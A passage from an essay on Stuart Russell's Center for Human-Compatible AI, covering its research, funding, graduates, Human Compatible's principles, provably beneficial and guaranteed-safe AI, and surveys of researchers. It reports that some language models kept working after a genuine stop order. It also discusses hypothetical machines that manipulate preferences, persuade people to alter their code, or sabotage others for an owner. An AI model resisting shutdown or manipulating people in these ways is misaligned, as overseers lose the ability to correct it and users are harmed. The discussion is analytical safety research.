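In practice the three overlap. The 2015 paper uses "robust" to mean that the benefits are guaranteed, which covers nearly everything Russell wanted. CHAI also does conventional robustness research. If a machine serves two people who want different things, watching them won't settle the ethical question of whose wishes should come first. Russell taught a course on such problems in 2020 with two philosophers and an economist. He is also the first director of a separate Berkeley center for ethics and science, which the Kavli Foundation announced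 in 2021.

### Research

Assistance games are CHAI's best-known contribution, and people sometimes claim too much for them. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, written for donors, credits CHAI with a proof that these games lead to systems "necessarily deferential to humans". In CHAI's own *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) is more careful, saying that the off-switch paper took "a bite out of" the problem but didn't fully solve it, since the machine's prior might be wrong.

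Other CHAI researchers looked beyond people's behavior for evidence of what they want. A machine can treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence that is reliable in the situations the designer had in mind and doubtful elsewhere. It can also learn from the state of the world. If a robot finds an intact vase in a busy corridor, it can infer that people have been taking care not to break it, even if it has never seen anyone walk past. This gives the robot some reason to leave things as they are until it knows more.

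CHAI's researchers also studied machines that serve several people, including how parties with different beliefs could share control of one system. Andrew Critch, the center's first research scientist, and David Krueger tried to catalog the ways AI might threaten human existence, paying particular attention to harm from interactions among many separate systems. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, published a method for estimating how far a recommender system shifts people's preferences and penalizing it for doing so. Their work treated the subject more carefully than Russell's public statements about social media did.

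In research on robustness, CHAI researchers and their collaborators found a simple strategy that beat Go programs far better than any human player. Russell says no human would fall for it. He takes the result as evidence that such programs don't really understand Go, and that it isn't enough for an AI system to seem to work. The games show that a program can perform very well on average and still have a serious weakness. But the programs' objective was to win at Go, which is what their designers wanted, so the losses aren't evidence that the objective was wrong.

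CHAI researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, according to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022). They sent most of their work to mainstream conferences because Russell wanted the new model to become normal in AI rather than stay within a small community of safety researchers.

### Graduates and workshops

Russell had told the Future of Life Institute at the launch that he hoped to start training the researchers who would take the work forward, according to Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*. CHAI's *Our People* and its annual reports show where many of its doctoral students went:

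| Destination | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|
| Universities | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Companies | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |
| AI safety organizations | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |

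CHAI's students have joined, led, and founded other institutions. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Gleave founded FAR AI. As far as CHAI knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about misalignment and the new model.

It is hard to say how much of this CHAI caused. Strong Berkeley students tend to get good jobs anyway, and Sadigh came from another laboratory and worked with CHAI through Dragan. CHAI's influence is clearest in people who changed direction. Shah was studying programming languages before he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017. Fisac became interested through the 2016 course. The doctoral admissions committee for Berkeley's AI laboratory also noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI, though several CHAI professors were on the committee.

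The annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 50, then 90, then 150 in 2020, when it moved online. Just over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. These were self-reports, and most participants had come on the recommendation of earlier ones, so they were probably easier to influence than the average AI researcher. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* reached people who never attended. By 2020 it had over 1,700 subscribers, and its team had summarized almost 1,500 papers.

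After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, CHAI spent more time on regulation. Russell met officials or legislators from at least eight countries in the first half of 2023. CHAI says he was instrumental in getting recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's draft AI Act.

### CHAI in 2026

Russell still directs CHAI, and Mark Nitzberg, a computer vision specialist, is its executive director. In September 2026 the center's site listed ten faculty members, including every founder except Halpern. Griffiths has moved to Princeton but remains a member.

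The center's interests have widened. The call for posters for the *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists provably beneficial AI first and the safety of large language models second, and also includes interpretability, governance and formal verification. Some of the newer work studies the question behind the off-switch game without relying on its theorem. In 2025 Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut and two colleagues built a set of tests for machines that must learn when to act alone and when to ask an expert for help, according to CHAI news items copied by Longterm Wiki.

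Most of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. It added $200,000 for students and postdocs in November 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*. In 2021 it renewed its support with a five-year grant that it now puts at $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year. Further money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hires people and buys equipment for CHAI. Besides the $250,000 for engineers, this included Open Philanthropy funding of $705,000 for researchers and general support and $1,126,160 mainly for a computing cluster. A grant for interns started at $500,000 and had risen to $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

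With the founding grant, these come to about $20.8 million. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* reports that by June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $120,000. Dewey, who had drafted the research priorities with Russell, later worked for Open Philanthropy and investigated the $705,000 grant. A small group of people wanted this research done, and some of them helped decide who received funding for it.

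CHAI's current budget is harder to establish. A five-year grant made in 2021 should end in 2026 or soon after, and the only annual report linked from CHAI's *News* page covers the year to May 2023.

### The plan of 2014

In 2014 Russell expected a few years of work on a framework, followed by government money for a full programme. The framework appeared in 2016, about when he had expected, but the money for a large programme came from a private funder, within months of the first results. Government support stayed small. DARPA was paying for some of his research by 2016, but CHAI did not hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022, with money from the National Science Foundation.

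The framework cost far less than the center. Russell and his colleagues wrote the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning before CHAI opened, with support from the $342,727 grant. The millions of dollars that followed paid for other people to extend the framework, test it and find its faults, and for students who often went on to work on other topics.

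## Human Compatible and what "provably beneficial" means

Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, three years after CHAI began. He wrote it for general readers but also hoped to persuade specialists to rethink their assumptions. He first explains what intelligence is in people and machines, then discusses the misuse of AI and the difficulty of controlling machines more powerful than we are. In the last part, he proposes a new way of building AI that should keep it beneficial "forever". This is his fullest account of "provably beneficial AI", a phrase he had used since 2015.

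### Three principles

Russell summarizes his approach in three principles, which he offers as guidance for researchers rather than as laws for a robot to consult:

1. The machine has one objective, to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

"Preferences" here include everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell asks us to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole future life in enough detail to amount to living it. We prefer whichever life we would then choose.

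The first principle rules out a machine with interests of its own. A robot might protect itself to stay useful or to spare its owner a repair bill, but not for its own sake. The principle also rules out a machine that serves an ideal its designers admire, or that gives animals' welfare more weight than people give it. The second rules out a machine that is sure of its goal and so ignores people screaming at it to stop. The third rules out programming human preferences in by hand. It also excludes any supposed preference that would never affect even a hypothetical choice, and Russell thinks this is probably not a preference at all.

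The wording had changed since 2017, when Russell's slides referred to human "values" and called behavior the "best" source of information about them. Calling behavior the "ultimate" source is a stronger claim, because then even a book of moral philosophy counts as human behavior, not as a separate source against which a machine could check what it learns.

### Whose values?

Russell says the most common misunderstanding is that he wants to give machines a single value system of his own design. People ask whose values he will put in, and what gives a well-off white man from the West the right to choose them. He replies that he used "value" in the economist's sense, to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", and that putting values into machines is the mistake he wants people to stop making. He switched to "preferences" to avoid the confusion.

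His machines would learn a separate model of each person. That would mean eight billion models, but people have a great deal in common, and Facebook was already keeping profiles of more than two billion. A new household robot living with members of the Berkeley Green Party could raise its estimate of the probability that they were vegetarians before it had seen them eat, and lower it again if they ate whale meat. The robot would learn from people's behavior without copying it. If an official took bribes to pay for his children's education, it would learn that he badly wanted them educated, and look for a way to help that didn't hurt anyone.

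This answers the charge that Russell would impose his own tastes. But designers still have to decide how much weight each person gets, whether a wish to hurt someone counts, and whether to serve people's present preferences or their later ones. Watching people can't settle these questions, because people disagree about them too. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied to an essay arguing that aligning AI with universal values must mean recognizing plural beliefs and worldviews. He agreed, but called this "far from impossible to handle", and gave the example of an AI that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. Adding up utilities is itself a moral rule that many philosophers reject.

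### From a slide to a definition

On a 2015 slide, Russell proposed "Provably* beneficial* AI", with no footnotes for the asterisks, and then asked "Yes, but how?" His 2017 slides set out a method. Russell first defines a formal problem and assumes that the robot can solve it arbitrarily well. He then states a "desired theorem", that the human is provably better off with the robot. Finally, researchers gradually make the assumptions more realistic.

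Russell's 2017 paper *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* reports a first result of this kind. In some cases, a person's expected reward is higher when the robot is available, whatever the person's reward function is. Russell calls the assumptions "reasonable (if not strictly true)". In a later chapter, he writes more cautiously that the robot has "non-negative value" to people, meaning they are at least no worse off, if its prior meets certain conditions.

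The phrase "whatever the reward function" means that the guarantee holds whatever Harriet's preferences are, not just on average. In the earlier example, the robot thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to Harriet. If it books without asking and she hates the hotel, she could lose as much as 40. If it asks and she answers correctly, she can't lose, because she can refuse a hotel she doesn't want.

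Being better off with a machine than without it is also a low standard, since a robot that saved Harriet one minute a year would meet it. In the book, Russell hopes for a stronger theorem. Given a machine's components, how they connect and how they learn, it would show that the machine's behavior is very probably very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve, however intelligent the components become. If the best such robot would be worth 100 to Harriet, a robot worth 1 would meet the slides' standard but fall far short of the book's. The book's standard is essentially bounded optimality, which Russell proposed in the 1990s, with Harriet's preferences replacing a utility function supplied by someone else.

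### A theorem, a program and a prediction

People can use "provably beneficial" to make three different claims:

- A theorem about a model: in an assistance game that meets certain assumptions, Harriet is no worse off with Robbie.
- A guarantee about a program: the software in this particular robot plays the game as the theorem requires.
- A prediction about the world: when somebody takes the robot home, they will be no worse off.

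A mathematician can prove the theorem with pen and paper. The guarantee requires someone to check the software. The 2017 slides skip this step by assuming that the robot solves its problem arbitrarily well, but existing assistants only approximate the solution. The prediction depends on whether real people and kitchens fit the assumptions, and no proof can show that they do.

Russell calls the phrase "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise". He gives the example of digital protocols that mathematicians had proved secure. Attackers got around the proofs by listening to the keyboard or measuring voltages on the power line, because the proofs covered only the digital process and not the physical computer. Similarly, designers might prove that a program can't rewrite its own code, but the program might learn to persuade a person to rewrite it.

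Engineers cope with false assumptions by learning when they matter. For example, treating a beam as rigid can fail under heavy compression, because a slight bend leads to more bending and the beam may collapse. Engineers then redo the analysis with a flexible beam. Russell similarly wants AI researchers to respond to a failed proof by improving the machine's design rather than adding a convenient assumption, such as that nobody will ever alter the code.

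Engineers have tested many beams to breaking point, whereas Russell says we have very little experience with the assumptions that theorems about beneficial AI will need. A proof is still useful because it lists what has to be checked, but a prediction based on it is less certain than the proof itself. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the program is faulty and, independently, a 20 per cent chance that its owner doesn't fit the assumptions, the theorem applies with a probability of only 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent.

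Russell's three principles also leave open what "beneficial" means once the person in the model starts to resemble real people.

### A user who wants others harmed

Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, that cares only about Harriet. She has double-booked her wedding anniversary and a meeting with the secretary-general of the UN, so Robbie arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet legally liable wouldn't help much, because a loyal robot would then delay planes in ways nobody could trace to her. If Harriet were a sadist, Robbie would look for ways to hurt people for her pleasure.

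Russell therefore wants machines to consider everyone's preferences, and he uses a simple model to show what that involves. Alice's overall utility is a + Cb, where a is her own well-being, b is Bob's, and C measures how much she cares about Bob. If Bob cares only about himself, the sum of their utilities is a + (1 + C)b. When C is −0.5, Alice enjoys Bob's suffering, but Robbie, a robot that maximizes this sum, still gives Bob's well-being half weight and will help him. When C is −2, the weight is −1, and Robbie maximizes the sum by making Bob miserable. Ten people who each have a C of −0.2 towards Bob also bring his weight down to −1. Adding up preferences protects people from one person's mild malice, but not from intense malice or from mild malice shared by many people.

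Russell's answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that we should ignore preferences for other people's suffering. Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". In 2017 he had hoped to avoid imposing such limits, which he thought would be culturally relative. He suggested a test in the spirit of Kant instead. A reward function that gives other people no weight would fail the test as inconsistent, because nobody would get much reward if everyone had it. The later answer is simpler and probably better, but it requires designers to build in an exception to the first principle.

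Envy makes the exception hard to apply. Russell tells of a farmer in Bangladesh who lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbor had lost even more. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a C of 0.5, but also loses 0.3 for every unit by which he is better off than she is. Her utility is a + 0.5b − 0.3(b − a), or 1.3a + 0.2b. She makes the same trade-offs between herself and Bob as someone with no envy and a C of about 0.15. Robbie should give Bob's well-being more weight if Alice is envious than if she just cares little about him, but it can't tell which is true from those trade-offs.

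### People who want different things

A machine that serves one person is beneficial if it leaves her better off. A machine that serves two people might take something worth 10 from Alice to give Bob something worth 15. The total rises by 5, but Alice is worse off than she would be without the machine. So the desired theorem doesn't simply extend to a population. Researchers have to either redefine "beneficial" in terms of the total or require that nobody lose, and that requirement would rule out most decisions that affect millions of people.

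Russell starts by adding up everyone's utilities with equal weight, and cites a theorem of Harsanyi's in support. Under fairly weak assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent acting for a population must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But it also assumes that the members all have the same beliefs. Suppose Alice wants to go to the movies and is 90 per cent sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is 90 per cent sure of sunshine. If Robbie promises the movies in rain and the beach in sunshine, each child sees a 90 per cent chance of getting their way, so both prefer this to tossing a coin. In effect, Robbie has agreed to give more weight to whoever turns out to be right, so if it rains, Alice's preferences count nine times as much as Bob's.

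Adding up people's utilities also requires a common scale. Alice may value a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000, and either way she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that comparing utilities between people is meaningless. But Russell suspects that people's scales differ, though usually not by very large factors, and thinks machines could estimate them from observation and perhaps from neuroscience.

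A robot that gave everyone's preferences equal weight would be hard to sell, even if it could add them up perfectly. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot, Robbie, tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help neither Harriet nor the Somalis. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to what she paid, and that society may have to compensate her for the time Robbie spends helping others. This is sensible, but it abandons equal weights, and he has no theorem for how much loyalty is right. He also admits that he hasn't read most of the literature on trade-offs between people.

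### Preferences that a machine can change

Russell calls the plasticity of human preferences "a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI". Forbidding machines to change those preferences wouldn't work, because any useful machine changes what people experience, and experience changes what people want.

Suppose Harriet now values an evening at the theater at 10 points and an evening of television at 2. Each month, Robbie can arrange either three theater evenings, worth 30 points to her, or ten television evenings, worth 20. But it could also spend the month getting her hooked on a series, after which she would value each television evening at 8 points. Ten television evenings would then be worth 80 points to her, compared with 30 for the three theater evenings. A machine that gets credit for satisfying whatever preferences she ends up with therefore has a reason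 to change them.

In 2017 Russell suggested having the machine maximize the person's original reward function, so that it would have no reason to change her preferences. But the machine would then keep serving preferences she had genuinely outgrown, like the textbook's example of a machine built in 1800 with the morals of the day. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that machines should follow people's current preferences as they change, which again gives the machines a reason to change those preferences.

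Russell distinguishes changing a preference from discovering one. He had never tasted durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, so he didn't know whether he would like it. A robot that offered him some would be helping him find out. For cases where preferences do change, he proposes that machines learn which *processes* of change people find acceptable. Someone might welcome whatever changes came from travel, debate or long reflection, without knowing in advance what they would be, but object to changes caused by drugs or manipulation.

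This helps with the television series, since Harriet would probably object if she knew what Robbie was doing. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because people's views about acceptable processes can change too, and a machine could influence them. Russell also concedes that people will disagree about which processes are neutral. A few months abroad probably makes most people more sympathetic to foreigners, and someone who values loyalty to their own country might not call that neutral.

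### People who act against their own interests

The Go champion Lee Sedol played at least one move that guaranteed his loss to DeepMind's program AlphaGo, although he obviously wanted to win. Russell uses the case to show that a machine must understand the limits of people's thinking before it can infer their preferences from their behavior. He adds that people also choose the next step in whatever they are already doing, rather than considering every possible life, and that they act in anger and regret it.

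Programs usually represent people's mistakes much as the off-switch paper did, by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(kU), where U is the option's value to the person and a higher k means fewer mistakes. Suppose tea is worth 2 more than coffee to Harriet, and k is 1. She picks tea about 88 per cent of the time. Now suppose tea is worth 2 less than coffee to her and k is −1, so that she tends to pick whatever she likes least. The two minus signs cancel, and she again picks tea about 88 per cent of the time. Her choices alone can't show which explanation is right, however many we observe. We reject the second because we already know that people don't usually choose what they like least.

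*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that favoring simpler explanations doesn't solve this either. Human behavior may be the ultimate source of information about preferences, but a machine also needs a theory of how people think. If the theory describes Harriet badly, the machine may treat what she really wants as a mistake and override it.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether someone has made a mistake. In an experiment that Russell takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another time they did the same, then kept it there for 30 more seconds with the water one degree warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer version, which contains all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman thought their memory had misled them, because people remember the worst moment and the end of an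 experience and mostly ignore its duration. Russell replies that people don't have to value an experience by adding up its moments. A memory can last for years, so they may reasonably care about it. Whether a robot would be beneficial or cruel in choosing the longer version for them depends on which view is right.

### Are preferences the right target?

Russell treats these as difficulties in finding out, combining and tracking preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is taking preferences as the target at all. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and say it makes four assumptions: that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that serving one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that serving many people means satisfying their combined preferences. They point out that Russell himself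 lists many of the resulting problems.

One of their objections is that some values have no common measure. Russell assumes that someone who had seen films of both her possible futures could say which life was better or that she was indifferent. Suppose Alice can't choose between life as a librarian and life as a coal miner. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 for the miner would lead her to choose mining. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent, and no pair of numbers represents how she sees the two lives. A machine that assigns the numbers anyway will make the choice for her.

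Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a machine that learns only the preferences misses what would lead someone to revise them. They would align a machine with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate the standards.

Negotiated standards deal rather well with some of Russell's hard cases. A good assistant doesn't delay planes for its employer, hurt people for her amusement or get her hooked on television, and it makes her dinner even if people in Somalia need help more. Nobody has to add up everyone's preferences to reach these answers. But negotiated standards will have gaps, like any contract or tax code, and a capable machine might find them. Russell's machine has a reason to ask about a situation that nobody foresaw, while a machine that follows standards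 has one only if the standards require it to ask. The two approaches could work together, with standards limiting what an assistant may do and uncertainty about preferences guiding it within those limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a decisive argument, and they haven't shown that standards would hold up better than preferences against a superintelligent machine.

### Guaranteed safe AI

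Russell had meanwhile co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio, Tegmark, Zhi-Xuan and others. Its proposal does not require a complete account of what people want. The paper describes systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

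The AI needn't be uncertain about anybody's preferences, and it could be an ordinary neural network. The proposal also replaces "beneficial" with "safe", which is easier to define because it means writing down what must never happen rather than everything people want. In the earlier example of a machine that divides 10 units between output and clean air, engineers could require at least 4 units of clean air and prove that the machine always provides them. The worst it could then do is choose 6 units of output and 4 of clean air, which gives the person 24 out of a possible 25. But a specification, like an objective, can still leave something out, such as the person's need for quiet.

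The larger difficulty is the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model things like the human body accurately enough to prove much about the threats that matter most. His argument is convincing for a threat like a new virus, where a small error in the biology could be fatal, but less so for narrow tasks. Engineers could prove that the software controlling a valve never lets the pressure exceed a certain level, and add a monitor that closes the valve whenever the readings depart from the model. The more freely a machine can act, the more of the world its model has to describe, so guarantees are hardest to get for the general-purpose machines that worried Russell.

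### Reviews of the book

Newspaper reviewers mostly admired *Human Compatible*. Ian Sample of The Guardian called it "the most important book on AI this year". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued it partly as a sign of what eminent scientists were now willing to write. James McConnachie of The Times thought the technical parts were too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. His complaint about the philosophy is fair when applied to the chapter on human preferences, which raises more problems than it solves, though Russell doesn't claim otherwise.

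Critics mainly attacked the book's account of the danger. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed it for *Nature* and wasn't convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He also saw no intelligence in Russell's imaginary machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that a machine might not be able to combine the flexibility of human thought with the speed and precision of a computer.

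Language models have since weakened Mitchell's second argument, because they combine speed with a breadth that no machine had in 2019. They give some support to the first, because they acquired a good deal of common sense along with their other abilities. But some of them kept working after they had confirmed that an order to stop was genuine, so a machine that can identify what people want doesn't always do it.

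Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, agreed with Russell about replacing the standard model but disagreed in the *Alignment Newsletter* about how powerful AI would arrive. Russell expected it to need several conceptual breakthroughs, while Shah thought learning alone might be enough. In 2017 Russell had written that no practical method existed for inventing high-level actions such as "write slides for tomorrow's lecture", which language models now do routinely. Shah's view has held up better, which matters for provable benefit because it is much harder to prove anything about a large trained network than about a program whose parts somebody designed.

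### The interview of October 2026

In his interview with The Information about OpenAI's scrapped model, Russell said he regretted the term "value alignment" and called perfect alignment unattainable. According to InternetUA, he also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

Russell had said much the same for years, so this is less of a retreat than it sounds. In 2017 he wrote that a machine might never be completely certain of human values, and the second principle makes sense only if perfect alignment isn't available at the start. He had already given up the word "values" in the book. He regrets a name that suggests the opposite of his proposal.

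His view of regulation has changed more. In 2019 Russell wrote that researchers should first design systems that were provably safe and beneficial, and that only then would it "make sense to attempt general regulation of AI". By 2026 he wanted governments to require certification without waiting for such a design. InternetUA's account of the interview mentions this demand, which he had explained in The Guardian in September. He was responding to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. According to InternetUA, Russell objected that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown happens to provide. He gave the example of a new aircraft, which flies only after it has passed its tests and received a certificate, even if that takes more than a year. He acknowledged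 that Amodei's plan also included certificates for models that reach a certain level of capability.

Russell wants the risk of losing control to be about 1 in 100 million a year. Testing can't establish this, because regulators would need to see about 300 million years of operation without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of it, and a single failure might be irreversible. They would have to rely on a mathematical proof instead, and its assumptions would have to be almost certainly true. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the assumptions were false, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year if they were, that alone would put the risk at a thousand times his limit. Russell wrote in the book that no one was close to such a proof for an intelligent machine in the real world. He gave this as his reason for putting off general regulation in 2019. In 2026, the lack of a proof would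 be a reason for regulators to refuse the certificate.

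## How Russell's standing affected the reception among AI researchers

Russell's arguments would be just as good or bad if an unknown student had made them. But people who discussed the arguments often mentioned who he was, and some gave him money or a platform partly for that reason. His standing could have influenced other AI researchers in three ways:

- Evidence: if someone who knows a field well believes a claim about it, that is a reason to believe the claim.
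- Permission: people who already agree with an unfashionable view risk less by saying so once a respected colleague has.
- Access: a famous professor can reach conferences, students, donors and officials more easily than an unknown author can.

An experiment could measure the effect of Russell's name by giving researchers the same argument, with his name attached for half of them, and comparing the two groups' agreement with it. His name shouldn't add much for someone who knows only that one eminent professor is worried. Suppose a field has 100 eminent professors, and each has a 2 per cent chance of endorsing a particular worry even if it is baseless. The probability that at least one of them endorses it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Knowing how many of the 100 are worried is much more informative.

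When a respected researcher voices a worry, others can become more willing to voice it in public, even if their opinions stay the same. Suppose five researchers privately share a worry. One will speak once a single respected colleague has, another once two people have, and so on. If Russell speaks, all five follow. To detect this effect, we would compare what researchers said in public with what they said in confidence, before and after he spoke. The effect of standing on access to funding and events is easier to trace, because funders and organizers sometimes record why they chose someone.

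### The surveys of machine-learning researchers

In May and June 2016 the research group AI Impacts and colleagues at Oxford and Yale wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 replied, or 21 per cent. Each person got a random selection of the questions. In one set, the survey team quoted the core of Russell's 2014 argument, including his claims about values and survival, his remark about unconstrained variables, and his reference to King Midas, and asked whether the argument "points at an important problem".

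AI Impacts asked the same question again in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| A very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
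| Replies to the survey as a whole | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

In 2023, 1,322 people answered this question. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ*, which cites work from 2025, still lists the results as "coming soon".

In 2016, 70 per cent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, and 86 per cent did in 2023. But in 2016 only 8 per cent thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 63 per cent thought it less valuable. AI Impacts therefore overstated researchers' support when it concluded in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that machine-learning researchers broadly supported both the premises and the conclusions of arguments about AI safety. By 2023, 31 per cent thought the work more valuable and 30 per cent thought it less valuable. The share who thought the problem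 harder than others in the field rose from 33 per cent in 2016 to 57 per cent in 2023.

The 70 per cent who agreed that the problem was important didn't necessarily share Russell's fear. The excerpt they read ended with King Midas and left out his next point, that a highly capable machine could do irreversible harm. A researcher who had watched a program exploit a badly written reward function could consider the problem important without expecting it to endanger anyone.

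People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. The organizers tried to prevent this by keeping the subject out of their invitations, and in 2023 they described the topic only as the future of AI progress. That year, 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over its content. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else, 5 per cent. These checks make it unlikely that a few enthusiasts produced the results, though they concern the questions on extinction rather than the one about Russell's argument.

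### Did they see his name?

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the survey asked AI researchers about a passage beginning "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument", and AI Impacts kept those words in 2022 and 2023. Everyone who got the question saw Russell's name, so nobody can separate what they thought of the argument from whatever they thought of him. The organizers don't seem to have asked whether people had heard of him.

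The organizers could easily have tested whether Russell's name affected the answers. They already gave different wordings of other questions to random halves of the sample and found that apparently trivial changes had large effects. In 2023, people asked when machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years. If half of the 1,322 people had read Russell's argument without his name, the organizers could probably have detected a difference of about five percentage points.

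Another question in the same surveys quoted an argument that AI could speed up its own development, and introduced it with "Some people have argued the following". In 2016, 50 per cent of respondents thought this argument unlikely to be correct, whereas 30 per cent dismissed Russell's. But the difference doesn't measure the effect of his name, because the arguments and the questions also differed, and people can think a problem important even if it probably won't arise.

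In 2023, 55 per cent of the researchers surveyed said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. So researchers were much more receptive to Russell's argument than to public concern in general. His reputation may have helped, but his argument was also more careful than the average newspaper story. It began by dismissing the "spooky emergent consciousness" that many researchers found silly.

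Russell's name can't easily explain the rise in agreement, because the question included it every time, unless researchers had come to give it more weight, perhaps after *Human Compatible* in 2019. Either way, the surveys brought his account of the problem to many of the thousands of machine-learning researchers who took part, whether or not they had heard of MIRI or Bostrom.

### The poll of AAAI fellows

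In 2016 Russell also took part in a dispute about what experts believed. Oren Etzioni, a professor at the University of Washington who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had the AAAI send an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows that March. The association gives this title to people with a long record of significant work in AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, there was only one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

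| Answer | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results on 20 September under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5 per cent of the answers fell into that category. He also complained that Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers for evidence of when human-level machines would arrive.

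Russell had answered the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he was one of the experts who saw no threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing, not threats. People who expect a danger in forty years can still think it serious, as many do about climate change. They added that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

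Dafoe and Russell said that Bostrom had asked about threats. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a questionnaire they gave to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also found no conflict between the two surveys on timing, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50 per cent. They accused Etzioni of attacking Bostrom personally and ignoring the main argument of his book, which didn't depend on superintelligence being close.

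Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted his apology. He maintained that his article had offered unique data and that scientists should use data to assess statements about risk. He didn't say how a question about dates could show whether people felt threatened.

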